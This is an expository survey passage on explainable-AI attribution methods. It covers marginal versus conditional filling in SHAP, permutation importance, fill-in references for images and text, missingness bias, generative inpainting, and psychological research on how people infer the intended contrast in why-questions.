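Training adjusts a model's scores on the data manifold, the region of possible inputs where real data lies. It does little to constrain them outside that region, where many of the composites fall, and more flexible models are less predictable there. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, consider this unpredictability the clearest reason to avoid marginal filling.

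Two models can agree on every realistic input and still get different explanations. In the hiring data, no woman lifts well, so a model that recommends only men who lift well gives every applicant the same score as a model that recommends everyone who lifts well.

| Model | Marginal: "male" | Marginal: "good lifter" | Conditional: "male" | Conditional: "good lifter" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends men who lift well | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.028 | 0.472 |
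| Recommends everyone who lifts well | 0 | 0.50 | 0.028 | 0.472 |

Frye and colleagues consider it an advantage of conditional filling that it explains such models identically. Whether it is one depends on the question being asked. The models are interchangeable if the data covers everyone who will ever apply. But if a woman who lifts well might apply next year, one of the models would reject her because of her sex, and only marginal filling gives any sign of this.

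Frye and colleagues worry more about the reverse case, in which a model does treat the sexes differently but marginal filling hides it. If the other features determine a person's sex, a developer can replace the sex input with a formula that reconstructs it from them. The new model makes the same predictions, with the same bias, but marginal filling gives sex an attribution of zero because sex is no longer an input.

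They tried something similar on census data. They trained a neural network to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The altered network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data. Averaged over the data, marginal filling now gave sex an attribution of zero, while conditional filling gave much the same attributions for both networks.

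The zero is correct in that changing the entry for sex does not change the score, but it is misleading about whether the network distinguishes between men and women, which it can do through other columns, such as whether someone is a husband or a wife. Conditional filling cannot show that a model is biased either. In the last table, it gives "male" 0.028 even for the model that recommends everyone who lifts well, because lifting and sex are correlated. An auditor still has to decide which correlations are objectionable.

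In Frye and colleagues' other main test, the correct explanation was known. They generated datasets of 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, the features were all close to 0 or all close to 1. The rest were outliers, in which the first five features were close to one of these values and the other fifteen were close to the other. They trained a model that detected the outliers perfectly, and counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless the first five features had the five largest attributions. With marginal filling, a quarter of the explanations were wrong when there was very little noise, and two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional filling produced far fewer errors.

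The composites caused the errors. Suppose most of an outlier's features, including the seventh, are close to 0, and all of a reference point's features are close to 1. Moving only the seventh feature into the reference point creates a composite with one anomalous value, so the model gives it a higher outlier score. SHAP then credits the feature for an anomaly that SHAP itself created. The test demonstrates the problem fairly, but it favors conditional filling in one respect, because Frye and colleagues generated the data themselves and could sample from the true conditional distributions.

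With n features, there are up to 2ⁿ of these distributions to estimate. Aas and colleagues use statistical approximations, and Frye and colleagues train a second model to generate plausible values or to predict v(S) directly. Errors in these estimates affect the attributions. TreeExplainer can avoid the extra modelling by calculating without a background dataset, but when Frye and colleagues tested this on survey data about drug use, the results were closer to those of marginal filling.

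That test also shows that, for an accurate model, conditional filling measures how much information each feature carries about the real outcome. The test used a model trained to predict LSD use from the use of ten other drugs, and 1,024 further models, one for every subset of the ten. The gain in accuracy from adding a drug to the inputs closely matched its average attribution under conditional filling. These attributions are useful to someone studying drug use, but they describe the data as much as the model.

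### Extrapolation

Permutation importance, an older method that scores a feature for the model as a whole, also provides evidence about what flexible models do with unrealistic inputs. It shuffles one column of the data and measures how much the model's accuracy drops. Shuffling breaks the link between that column and the others, just as marginal filling does. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out that if a model includes both gender and pregnancy, testing the importance of pregnancy this way means running the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

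In one simulation, the outcome depended on ten features through a known linear formula, so the true order of importance was known. The first five features each had a coefficient of 1. When the features were independent, linear models, random forests and neural networks all ranked them correctly. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, the random forests and neural networks ranked those two above the other three, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. The linear models still ranked the features correctly. Larger samples removed the error when the correlation was weak, but it persisted even at 5,000 observations when the correlation was strong.

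For random forests, they traced the error to the way decision trees score regions that contain no training data. If two features rise and fall together, the data forms a diagonal band, with no cases that have a high value of one and a low value of the other. Each tree still scores these empty regions, using the average of the training cases in the same leaf, which may come from either end of the band. Shuffling one feature moves cases into the empty corners, where the trees' scores differ sharply from the original ones, so the shuffled feature looks important even if it has no influence on the outcome.

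*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) repeats this test case with a similar result. With unrestricted shuffling, the estimates for the two correlated features differ from their true importance, and restricting the shuffling lowers the estimates.

Neither work tested SHAP, whose averages over coalitions could dampen or amplify the effect. Kumar and colleagues still apply the argument to marginal filling in general, and cite work by Slack and colleagues showing that developers can exploit the weakness to make explanations misleading about realistic inputs. Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate illegally on realistic inputs but behave differently on the composites that KernelSHAP generates, so the explanations look fair.

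### The duplicated feature

Conditional filling also has a weakness, which Kumar and colleagues demonstrate by adding a column that copies an existing one. Suppose a model approves a loan only if the applicant is employed and owns a home. Half of all applicants are employed, half own a home, and the two are independent, so the average score is 0.25. An applicant who meets both conditions scores 1, which leaves a difference of 0.75 to divide among the inputs. Now suppose the data includes another column for whether the applicant pays property tax, which homeowners, and only homeowners, pay.

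| Conditional attribution | Two columns | Three columns |
|---|---|---|
| Employed | 0.375 | 0.417 |
| Owns a home | 0.375 | 0.167 |
| Pays property tax | – | 0.167 |
| Total | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The predictions are unchanged, but employment now has two and a half times the attribution of each copy of home ownership, where before the two features were equal. Adding the two copies together does not restore the original result either, because they sum to 0.333. Employment gains because it adds 0.5 when home ownership is already fixed and only 0.25 when it is not, and it now follows home ownership more often. With two columns, home ownership precedes employment in half of the orders. With three, at least one of the copies precedes it in two thirds of them.

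Kumar and colleagues point out that if one copy is a sensitive feature and the other an innocent-looking proxy, two fairness audits of the same model could reach different numbers just because only one listed the proxy as a feature. They mention a partial solution by Frye and colleagues, who suggested adding causes before their effects instead of averaging over all orders. If home ownership causes the tax payments, only the three orders that add home ownership before the tax column count. The tax column then gets nothing and home ownership gets 0.333, the sum of the two copies' earlier shares. But employment stays at 0.417, so this does not restore the equal split, and the method requires knowing which features cause which.

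Marginal filling avoids this problem as long as the model ignores the extra column. The attributions remain 0.375, 0.375 and zero. But if the model uses the tax column instead of home ownership, the tax column receives the 0.375, even though the predictions are the same for every real applicant. Chance in training can determine which of two identical columns a model uses. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two fillings a catch-22.

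### Excluding only impossible combinations

*RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) rules out impossible composites without estimating how likely the possible ones are. It takes rules from the database that the training table came from, or looks for them in the table itself. In the paper's main example, a loan dataset has columns for age and life stage, and age determines life stage. KernelSHAP can combine an age of 35 with the life stage "older". RelShap fills in "middle" whenever the coalition includes an age of 35, and draws values for unconstrained columns from the background as usual.

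For one rejected applicant, KernelSHAP gave life stage the largest attribution, 0.23, while RelShap gave it zero and ranked age first. Lee and colleagues computed both sets of attributions exactly, so sampling error cannot explain the difference.

The test of which answer was better used an invented model. Its score depends only on whether the applicant is over 50, unless the combination of age and life stage is impossible, in which case the model also adds an arbitrary amount.

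| Method | Coalitions that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP (marginal) | 31.8% |
| Conditional SHAP (estimated) | 4.8% |
| ManifoldShap (restricted to an estimated manifold) | 5.1% |
| RelShap | 0% |

As the arbitrary amount increased, KernelSHAP ranked life stage above age increasingly often. The methods in the middle rows were less sensitive but still did so for a substantial share of applicants. RelShap never did, but the design made that almost certain, since the only misleading behaviour was on inputs that RelShap excludes. The experiment does show that estimated conditional distributions can include some impossible cases.

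Lee and colleagues also tested nine datasets, most of them not built for the purpose, and found that roughly two thirds to three quarters of the coalitions in ordinary Shapley estimators violated at least one such rule. The explanations usually changed when they enforced the rules. They did not test whether people found the new explanations better, and they note that a rule found by chance in a small dataset would distort the results.

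The objection to conditional filling also applies to RelShap. If a model used only life stage, fixing the age would also fix the life stage and so determine the score. If these were the only two features, age would receive half the credit even though the model doesn't use it, just as lifting ability did in the hiring example. RelShap also has an optional mode that uses the original database records. In that mode, if only one applicant is 35, fixing the age also fixes that person's employment and transactions, which brings back the problem of rare values.

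### Whether a foil must be possible

A question of the form "why P rather than Q?" can have an answer even when Q is impossible. The number 91 could not have been prime, but we can still answer "Why is 91 composite rather than prime?" by pointing out that 91 is 7 times 13. In most questions about a classifier, the outcome foil is possible. For example, the model could have approved a loan that it denied. But the inputs that SHAP uses to get from one outcome to the other may not be possible.

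Whether the altered inputs must be realistic depends on whether the question is about the program or the borrower. The program can score any row in the right format, including a loan whose total is not the product of its instalment and its months. Such a row is a legitimate alternative when the question is about the program, and it may even occur in use, because clerks mistype numbers and databases contain stale entries. It is useless for a question about the borrower, because no borrower could have had such a loan.

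The woman who lifts well is missing from the data but, unlike the inconsistent loan, she could exist. Methods that learn what is realistic from data cannot distinguish the two, because neither appears in the data. A rule such as "the total is the instalment times the months" can, if it comes from knowledge of loans and not from a pattern in the table. An automatic search of the hiring data would find that every good lifter is a man, and accepting this as a rule would exclude the comparison that exposes the discrimination.

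A foil need not be likely either. Merrick and Taly ask that references be relevant, though they also cite psychological research that might seem to favour common cases, in which people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. For example, to explain why a program gave a student's work a B+, they would compare it with work that received an A−, the next grade up, however few such submissions there are. In the hiring data, the most common references explain nothing because they are identical to the applicant being explained.

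A comparison should be informative about the thing in question, and the likelihood of the altered input matters only as far as it affects this. Under Lipton's difference condition, the two cases should share what the questioner takes for granted and differ in what might explain the outcome. An unrealistic composite can satisfy this condition, since it may differ from a real case in a single entry. But its score may be an artifact of the classifier extrapolating beyond its training data. The comparison then correctly shows what the classifier does with that entry, but reveals little about what it learned from real cases.

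Lee and colleagues describe the choice between the fillings as being "true to the model" or "true to the data", a contrast they trace to a 2020 paper by Chen and colleagues. On that view, the right filling depends on the purpose of the explanation. Someone who asks whether a program uses the entry for sex does not need realistic alternatives, and should prefer marginal filling because it assigns zero to an entry the program doesn't use. The same holds for an engineer who wants to know what a faulty sensor reading would do.

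Realistic alternatives matter when the question is about people or things in the world. Someone who asks what an applicant's postcode reveals about her likely score, including through its links with income and ethnicity, needs conditional filling. So does a scientist using a model to find out which measurements carry information about a disease. In both cases, conditional filling can attribute importance to features that the model does not use, and whoever presents the explanation should say so.

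If a refused applicant asks why the model didn't approve her and wants to read each number as the effect of a difference between two people, the reference and the composites must all be possible applicants. Neither filling method quite ensures this. Marginal filling can create impossible loans, while conditional filling replaces the one reference she chose with a changing group. For columns tied together by definition, a simpler solution is to report a single attribution for the group, as Aas and colleagues suggest for dependent features. If SHAP also swaps the instalment, the number of months and the total as a block, every composite contains a consistent loan, and the applicant gets one number for the loan she asked for.

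## Deleted words and masked image regions

Software can leave a feature out of a table row by substituting the value from another row. This works less well for images and text, because the same pixel in another photograph usually shows something unrelated, and the fifth word of another review is unrelated to the fifth word of this one. The software can't leave a pixel empty either, because a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, needs a colour at every point. It can delete a word from a text, but this produces a different text, which may be ungrammatical or mean the opposite. The software therefore has to replace the feature with a stand-in, and the explanation compares the feature with that stand-in.

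Zero is often not a neutral reference value. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If zero stands for "absent", the model treats a missing measurement as a fatally low one. A patient whose blood sugar was actually zero would get an attribution of zero for it, because the value matches the reference.

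Each of the usual stand-ins implies a different alternative:

| Stand-in | What the feature is compared with | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Black, grey or another fixed colour | A flat patch of that colour | Regions that already have the colour get no credit |
| The patch's mean colour | The same patch without texture | Smooth regions barely change |
| Blur | The same scene out of focus | Rough shapes and colours survive |
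| Random noise | Static | It looks like nothing in ordinary photographs |
| Generated fill | What a second model expects there | The removed object may come back |
| Deleted word | A shorter text | The text may be broken or change its meaning |
| Mask token | A marker for a hidden word | The classifier may never have seen the marker in training |
| Likely substitute words | Other wordings that fit the context | The likeliest word is often the original |

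### A black reference image

The trouble with a fixed colour is easiest to see in integrated gradients, where the attribution of pixel i is

```
( x(i) − r(i) )  ·  average sensitivity of the score to pixel i
                    on the path from image r to image x
```

Here x is the image being explained and r is the reference image. If r is black, the first factor is zero for every black pixel of x, so that pixel gets an attribution of zero however much the network relies on it. Sturmfels and colleagues show this with a photograph of a killer whale, where the attributions omit the black parts of the animal.

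When LIME or SHAP masks image regions with black, a region that is already black doesn't change, so the method can't detect its effect on the prediction. The same happens to a patch of plain blue sky under LIME's default fill, which is the region's average colour. A score of zero for the black region satisfies Lipton's difference condition, because the region is the same in the image and the foil, but someone who asks why the network recognised a killer whale would expect its black skin to count. Filling with another colour causes the same problem for regions of that colour.

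*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, reports that zero is still the default reference value in many implementations and is often pathological for images. It adds that with a black reference, an attribution mixes up a pixel's importance to the model with its distance from black.

Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternatives. One sets every pixel to the extreme furthest from its actual value, so that no pixel matches the reference. This removes the blind spot, but the resulting image contains a lot of information about the original and represents absence poorly. A blurred reference gives little credit to pixels that resemble their neighbours. A random-noise reference matches some pixels by chance, but averaging over many noise images fixes this. The last option averages over photographs from the training data, much as SHAP averages over background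 rows.

To test these references, they ranked the pixels of 1,000 correctly classified photographs by attribution, replaced the top-ranked pixels with a mean value or a blurred version, and recorded how fast the score of the correct class fell. Training photographs and uniform noise did better than most of the other references. The blurred reference did equally well when the replacement pixels were also blurred, which suggests that references do better when they resemble the replacement pixels. When they replaced a box around the centre of the attributions, all the references did about equally well, and only slightly better than random. They did not conclude which reference is best.

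People cannot settle the matter by looking at the pictures either. In one example, the brightness of the top-left corner of each image revealed which digit it showed, and the network relied on that corner. A simple edge detector, which does not use the network, outlined the digits and so produced the more convincing "explanation".

### Mazes and crossword puzzles

A classifier can also make errors because it responds to the appearance of the masked regions instead of what remains visible. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call this "missingness bias" in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-S, a small vision transformer, on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. ViT-S cuts an image into square patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position. A transformer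 can process any number of tokens, so the researchers could leave patches out of ViT-S's input, but for ResNet-50 they had to paint those regions black.

With half of each image painted black, ResNet-50 often predicted one of a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It classified a photograph of a flatworm with scattered black squares as a crossword puzzle, which the altered image somewhat resembles. Even with only a quarter of the image black, the predictions mostly had little to do with the original. They also changed quickly when the least salient patches were blacked out first, so lost evidence cannot be the main cause. ViT-S's predictions changed only after more of the image was masked, and then usually to a related class, such as sea slug for the flatworm.

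This affects the outcome foil. An attribution for "flatworm" is supposed to explain why the classifier outputs that class rather than any other. But masking makes mazes and crosswords the competing classes on the perturbed images, so the attribution contrasts "flatworm" with classes that nobody asked about.

Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours for the masked regions, and the top-ranked patches agreed across colours hardly more often than randomly chosen patches would. Agreement was perfect for ViT-S, but only because no fill colour was used, so it is not evidence that LIME's explanations of ViT-S were right.

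Their other test is more informative. They removed the top-ranked patches and checked how soon the prediction changed, using four rankings: LIME explanations of the network itself, of a copy trained from a different random start, and of the other type of network, plus a random order. On ResNet-50, all four changed the predictions about equally fast. On ViT-S, the network's own explanation changed them fastest and its copy's came second, as one would hope.

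Other flat colours and random pixels gave much the same results as black. Blurring reduced the bias, but one could still roughly tell what a completely blurred photograph showed.

Part of ViT-S's advantage came from the transformer design. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches instead of dropping them, ViT-S still did much better than ResNet-50, though not as well as with dropped tokens. Dropping tokens also removes the blind spot for black patches, because it changes the input even when the patch is already black.

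Later work supports dropping tokens but gives less reason to trust transformers in general. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) repeats the comparison on several example images and reports the same result. ResNet-50 misclassifies the masked images, while transformers classify them correctly when the masked tokens are dropped. But Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found a strong bias in a vision transformer they had trained to detect tumours in brain scans. It correctly predicted "tumour" for a whole scan but switched to "healthy" when they covered irrelevant regions with black patches, leaving the tumour visible. The errors were systematically biased towards "healthy", even when the masks avoided the centre of the scan, where a tumour was most likely to be.

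Using a transformer therefore doesn't help if the software still paints over image patches. Tools such as LIME must paint over them because they can only send the classifier complete images.

### Ways of removing a word

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five ways of removing words from a text:

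- delete the word and close the gap
- replace it with a mask token
- replace its numerical representation with zeros
- leave it in place but stop the network from attending to it
- average the predictions over likely substitutes.

They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, two transformer language models, on film reviews and on natural language inference. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured how far accuracy fell, taking a larger fall as a sign that the altered text was less familiar to the model. Accuracy fell least with mask tokens and blocked attention. With RoBERTa on the film reviews, deleting words lowered accuracy by up to 4.72 percentage points more than blocking attention to them. With BERT on the same reviews, replacing words with zeros lowered it by up to 10.45 points more than using mask tokens. Replacing words with likely substitutes produces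 the most natural texts, but it often lowered accuracy by over 10 points more than the best method did.

That last result may be due more to the measure than to the substitutes. A natural substitute can turn a favourable review into an unfavourable one. A classifier that then changes its answer is working properly, but accuracy against the old label would count the change as a failure.

The usual objection to using altered text that is foreign to the model is that one can't tell whether a score fell because information was lost or because the input was strange. Hase and colleagues do not find this convincing for a single trained model, because the change in words clearly caused the change in prediction. They object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data.

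They imagine a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To explain its score for "awful", the method replaces the input's only word with a mask token. The training data didn't include this token, so the classifier's score for it depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the random initial weights. Every explanation of this classifier would use that score as its outcome foil. Two copies trained on the same data could therefore produce different attributions for "awful" even if they gave every word in the dictionary the same score.

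Newer language models have not escaped the problem. Sridhar and colleagues included Llama-3.1-8B, a model that generates text, and found missingness bias when they replaced words in medical exam questions with a dummy word. (Llama-3.1-8B is small and no longer recent, so the size of the effect in the largest current models remains an open question.)

Generated text also brings a new difficulty, which *llmSHAP* (2025) examines. A language model can give different answers to the same shortened prompt, so the value of a coalition is an average over several answers rather than a fixed number. Some of the Shapley axioms can then fail. For example, a phrase with no influence on the model may still receive credit because the answers with and without it happened to differ.

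### Filling the gap with a second model

*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) proposes comparing an image with others that the classifier could have been given instead. Its method uses a generative model to fill the masked region with content that fits the rest of the image, which amounts to conditional filling for images.

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) built this idea into LIME in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*. Their version, LIME-G, differs from ordinary LIME only in how it fills the patches that LIME switches off. An inpainter, a network trained to complete photographs with missing regions, fills them in to match the rest of the picture, and the classifier scores the completed photograph.

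The fill greatly affects the classifier's predictions. With grey patches, the classifier labelled about a fifth of 100,000 perturbed images as jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). With generated fills, the predictions were spread almost evenly over the classes. In one photograph of a freight car, greying out part of the background cut the probability of "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.003, while greying out part of the car itself lowered it only to 0.391.

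They also checked how well each fill removes an object. They covered the bird in 1,000 photographs and counted how often a classifier still named the right species.

| The bird replaced by | Photographs still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated fill | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

Blurring the masked region or filling it with grey leaves the bird's outline visible. Filling it with noise removes the evidence most thoroughly, but produces an image unlike any real photograph.

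The gains in the explanations themselves were smaller. When the attributions were used to draw a box around the main object, LIME-G failed on 26.55% of images and LIME on 28.05%. The two were about equal on a measure of whether the classifier recognises the highest-rated region when shown only that region. LIME-G's attributions varied less between random runs overall, but LIME's were more stable on a group of images that were mostly of birds and medium-sized objects. Finding the object is weak evidence that an explanation is correct, since the classifier may be relying on the background.

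For text, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, proposed a similar method:

1. Hide one word.
2. Use BERT to estimate how likely each word in its vocabulary is to appear there.
3. Insert each candidate with a likelihood above 0.00001 and record the classifier's probability for the class.
4. Average these probabilities, weighted by the candidates' likelihoods.
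5. Convert the original probability and the average to log-odds, and subtract.

A classifier rates the review "It's also, clearly, great fun" positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token, which models use to fill empty positions, lowers this to 0.890, so the comma seems to matter. The probability is 0.977 if "a" replaces the comma and 0.457 if "not" does, but BERT gives "not" a likelihood of only 0.002, so it hardly affects an average weighted by likelihood. Across 500 explanations, words that people had marked as neutral received an average score of 0.053 with this weighted method and 0.175 with padding tokens.

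Kim and colleagues say explicitly that their method changes the question from how the classifier would react if the word were missing, which the older method tests, to how it would react if another word were in its place.

### When the fill restores what was removed

BERT's likeliest suggestion is often the word that has just been hidden. Let p be the likelihood of the original word. The average in step 4 then includes the original text with weight p, and the drop in probability is

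```
original − average  =  (1 − p) · ( original − average over the other words )
```

*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a film review that mentions a "good stepping stone". BERT predicts "stepping" with a likelihood p of 0.9793, so 1 − p is about 0.02. Even if every other word in its place would reverse the classifier's decision, "stepping" would keep only about a fiftieth of its effect. Log-odds can enlarge the difference when the classifier is nearly certain, but it still shrinks to zero as p approaches 1. When Pham and colleagues randomized the weights in the classifier's last layer, the scores of such words stayed near zero. A score of zero here shows only that the word was easy to guess, not whether the classifier used it.

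Pham and colleagues also questioned the evidence for the method. Kim and colleagues had tested it by replacing the words rated most important with BERT's best guesses and measuring how fast the classifier's confidence fell. Pham and colleagues repeated this test on film reviews, added a version that deletes the words instead, and included plain deletion among the methods compared. Lower scores are better.

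| Method of explanation | Test replaces words using BERT | Test deletes words |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over BERT's substitutes | 0.492 | 0.473 |
| Deleting the word | 0.507 | 0.424 |

Each method scored best on the test that removed words the same way it did. Four other measures, including retraining the classifier on altered texts and comparison with words that people had highlighted, provided no evidence that BERT's substitutes were better than deletion.

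The results for LIME were more favourable. Replacing each missing word with BERT's best guess improved LIME's explanations in the retraining tests, but not their agreement with people's highlights. The improvement is probably because LIME removes about half the words at once, which often leaves the text badly broken, whereas deleting a single word rarely affects a classifier much.

Inpainters have the same weakness. When Agarwal and Nguyen masked part of the freight car, the inpainter completed the car, so the alternative image still contained what they had meant to remove. When they masked everything except a bird, the inpainter added feathers and beaks to the background.

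One way to prevent this is to tell the generator what to put there. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text descriptions, to fill an explanation's highest-rated regions with the classifier's second most likely class. This makes the outcome foil explicit, and an explanation is good if filling those regions moves the prediction to that class. The method tests explanations but does not produce them. It fills at most half the image, because beyond that the generator often just adds another object.

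Generated fills also make the explanation depend on a second model. If an inpainter was trained on few images of snow without wolves, it may put a wolf back into a snowy scene, and the attributions would then reflect the inpainter's biases as well as the classifier's. Agarwal and Nguyen got similar overall results with a newer version of their inpainter, which is reassuring, but the two versions were closely related.

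### Training the classifier on masked inputs

Developers can train the classifier on altered inputs instead of making those inputs resemble ordinary ones. For every text in the training data, Hase and colleagues added a copy with the same label that kept a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. This lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but raised it on altered texts by up to 22.9 points. The choice of replacement for the deleted words then made almost no difference. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on photographs with half their patches painted black, and its LIME explanations then did better than the random order and the explanations of other networks. Retraining had little effect on ViT-S, which could already handle dropped tokens.

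A classifier trained on many inputs with missing parts learns to predict the label from what remains. Its score for a masked input is then an estimate based on partial information rather than an arbitrary result of its initial weights.

The drawback is that the explanation describes the retrained model rather than the original. If a hospital used the original classifier for last year's diagnoses, an explanation of a retrained copy may not apply to them. Hase and colleagues propose that developers avoid the mismatch by training the model this way from the start, so that the model people use is also the one they explain.

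Models trained on masked texts can behave very differently from ordinary models. In one experiment on natural language inference, Hase and colleagues searched at random for small sets of words that preserve a model's confidence in its prediction. For ordinary models, the best sets they found gave slightly higher confidence than the full text. For models trained on masked texts, the best sets lowered confidence by about 15 points. The researchers attribute the apparent success with ordinary models to those models' erratic behaviour on strange inputs, which makes it easier to find some fragment that drives confidence close to 1.

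Retraining is impossible for anyone who can only send inputs to someone else's model. Sridhar and colleagues designed their method, MCal, for such cases. It leaves the classifier alone and adds a small linear correction to its class scores:

```
corrected scores  =  W · (original scores)  +  b
```

They choose the matrix W and the vector b so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the original prediction for the whole input as often as possible. With two classes, this means fitting only six numbers. Because the bias grows with the masked share of the input, they recommend a separate correction for each share. On the brain scans, the correction improved LIME's and SHAP's rankings of the regions, judged by whether the top-ranked regions alone preserved the classifier's confidence. They report that the correction matches or beats remedies that need more computation in many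 of their tests.

MCal also changes the comparison. The correction uses only the class scores, so it cannot distinguish a mask over the tumour from one over a harmless part of the scan, and it is trained to predict "tumour" in both cases. The corrected score for a scan with its tumour hidden is therefore closer to "can't tell" than to "healthy". This suits a doctor who wants to know which regions the classifier needed for its prediction. But a doctor who asks why it predicted a tumour rather than a healthy brain needs a comparison with healthy tissue in the same place, which a blank patch doesn't provide, however well the classifier handles it.

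## Which alternative people have in mind, and how they read the tools

The doctor who wants a comparison with healthy tissue will probably just ask, "Why a tumour?", and a colleague would guess what she meant. LIME and SHAP use whatever comparison their settings specify. If that isn't the comparison she has in mind, the explanation may mislead her unless she notices the difference. Psychologists have some evidence about how people guess each other's foils, but there is less evidence about people who use classifiers, and most of it bears on foils only indirectly.

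### How people infer an unstated foil

According to norm theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller published in 1986, an event makes people think of alternatives to it, even if they had predicted nothing beforehand. They recall similar cases and imagine how this one could have gone, and the event seems normal or surprising by comparison. Asking why it happened then implies that something more normal could have happened instead. If a driver has an accident on the one day he takes an unusual route home, people tend to imagine him taking his usual route and rarely an even stranger one.

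In 1990, another psychologist, Denis Hilton, described explanation as a kind of conversation. The questioner asks because the event went against her expectations. A helpful answer tells her what she was missing and leaves out what she already knows, so the person answering has to guess what she expected.

These accounts can point to different foils, because learning what happened can change which alternative seems obvious. Besch and Gerstenberg tested this with 200 people in the United States, who read 15 short vignettes (five scenarios in three versions each). In one scenario, Sally opens a window and someone asks why. The question could mean why Sally rather than Frank opened it, why she didn't leave it shut, or why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead. The versions differ in who wants cooler air, whether it is hotter inside or outside, and which way of cooling the room works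 better.

One group of about 50 participants judged which contrast the questioner meant. Three other groups of about the same size each answered a different question by choosing among the alternative events. Besch and Gerstenberg then compared the share of people in these three groups who chose each alternative with the share in the first group who chose it as the foil.

| Judgement | Question put to the group | Correlation with foil choice | Variation explained |
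|---|---|---|---|
| Prior expectation | What could happen next? | 0.58 | 33% |
| Closeness | What is closest to what happened? | 0.62 | 37% |
| Hindsight expectation | What could have happened instead? | 0.82 | 67% |

Hindsight expectation was clearly the best predictor. When they combined all three judgements in one model, closeness added nothing measurable and prior expectation had a negative weight. They warn against reading much into that weight, because prior and hindsight expectations correlate at 0.86. In a separate test, hindsight expectation and closeness both predicted individual choices better than random guessing, while prior expectation did worse.

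One version of the window scenario shows how an event can change the foil. Only Frank wants cooler air, the air outside is hotter than the air inside, and the air conditioning works better than the window. Before anything happens, Frank is an obvious person to act. After learning that Sally opened the window, people may infer that she was hot too, or that she wanted to do Frank a favour, and then wonder why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead.

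The result fits norm theory well, but some of the correlation of 0.82 may only reflect how similar the two questions were. The hindsight question, "What could have happened instead?", is nearly the same as "What did the questioner mean?" when the answers to the second take the form "why this instead of that". The participants also chose from three ready-made foils and were told to assume that the questioner knew as much about the situation as they did. A loan applicant and the developer who answers her rarely have equal knowledge.

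Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same tasks to four language models and drew 50 answers from each model for every vignette. The model's most frequent foil matched the participants' in 12 of the 15 vignettes for Llama-3.1-70B, 10 for GPT-5.2, 6 for Mistral-7B and 5 for Qwen2.5-7B. Random choice would match in about 5. In the two models that matched most often, the model's own hindsight judgements explained some of the variation in foil choices, 31% for Llama and 37% for GPT-5.2. But none of the judgements predicted any model's individual choices better than guessing. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people who ask chatbots why-questions may need to state the foil.

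The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first, and newer models exist, so chatbots may now do better. Still, the results give little support for letting a language model guess a user's foil and pass it to an explanation tool without checking.

### When a classifier's output is unexpected

All the vignettes concern human actions, such as opening a window or walking a dog, and people may ask about classifiers differently. Besch and Gerstenberg cite one experiment closer to classification, in which Chin-Parker and Cantelon had people learn categories and explain why an item belonged to one of them. The explanations implicitly contrasted that category with another. So people probably think of a rival class when they explain a classification, at least if they have just learned the classes.

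Riveiro and Thill (2021) studied people's expectations of a text classifier in *That's (not) the output I expected!* They distinguished factual explanations, which give the text features that led to the output, from counterfactual ones, which address the output the user had expected. They predicted that factual explanations would suit correct outputs, because users expect those, and that counterfactual explanations would suit incorrect ones. They measured, among other things, participants' understanding of the system and satisfaction with the explanation. Riveiro (2024) reports in *Explanations, expectations and empirical studies* that the results supported the prediction about correct outputs but not the one about incorrect outputs.

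This failure is a problem for the view that naming the expected foil is enough. A wrong label is a surprise that should make people ask "why this rather than that?", and the counterfactual explanations contained the label they had expected. Other experiments test contrastive explanations differently, so the failure may be partly due to how Riveiro and Thill worded theirs.

Riveiro and Thill (2022) followed up in *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems* by asking people what they wanted to see. Participants read scenarios in which a text classifier did or did not behave as expected. One group, apparently of 162 people, chose from a list that included factual, counterfactual and hybrid explanations, other information, and no explanation. A second group, of 55 people, described what they wanted in their own words.

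When the output matched their expectations, most participants wanted no explanation, and those who did want one preferred a factual one. When it did not match, the multiple-choice group had no clear favourite. *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems* reports that participants who answered in free text slightly favoured a mechanistic explanation, one that describes how the system's internal workings produced the output. Riveiro and Thill note that the way they asked the question affected the answer, which could explain some of the disagreement in the wider literature.

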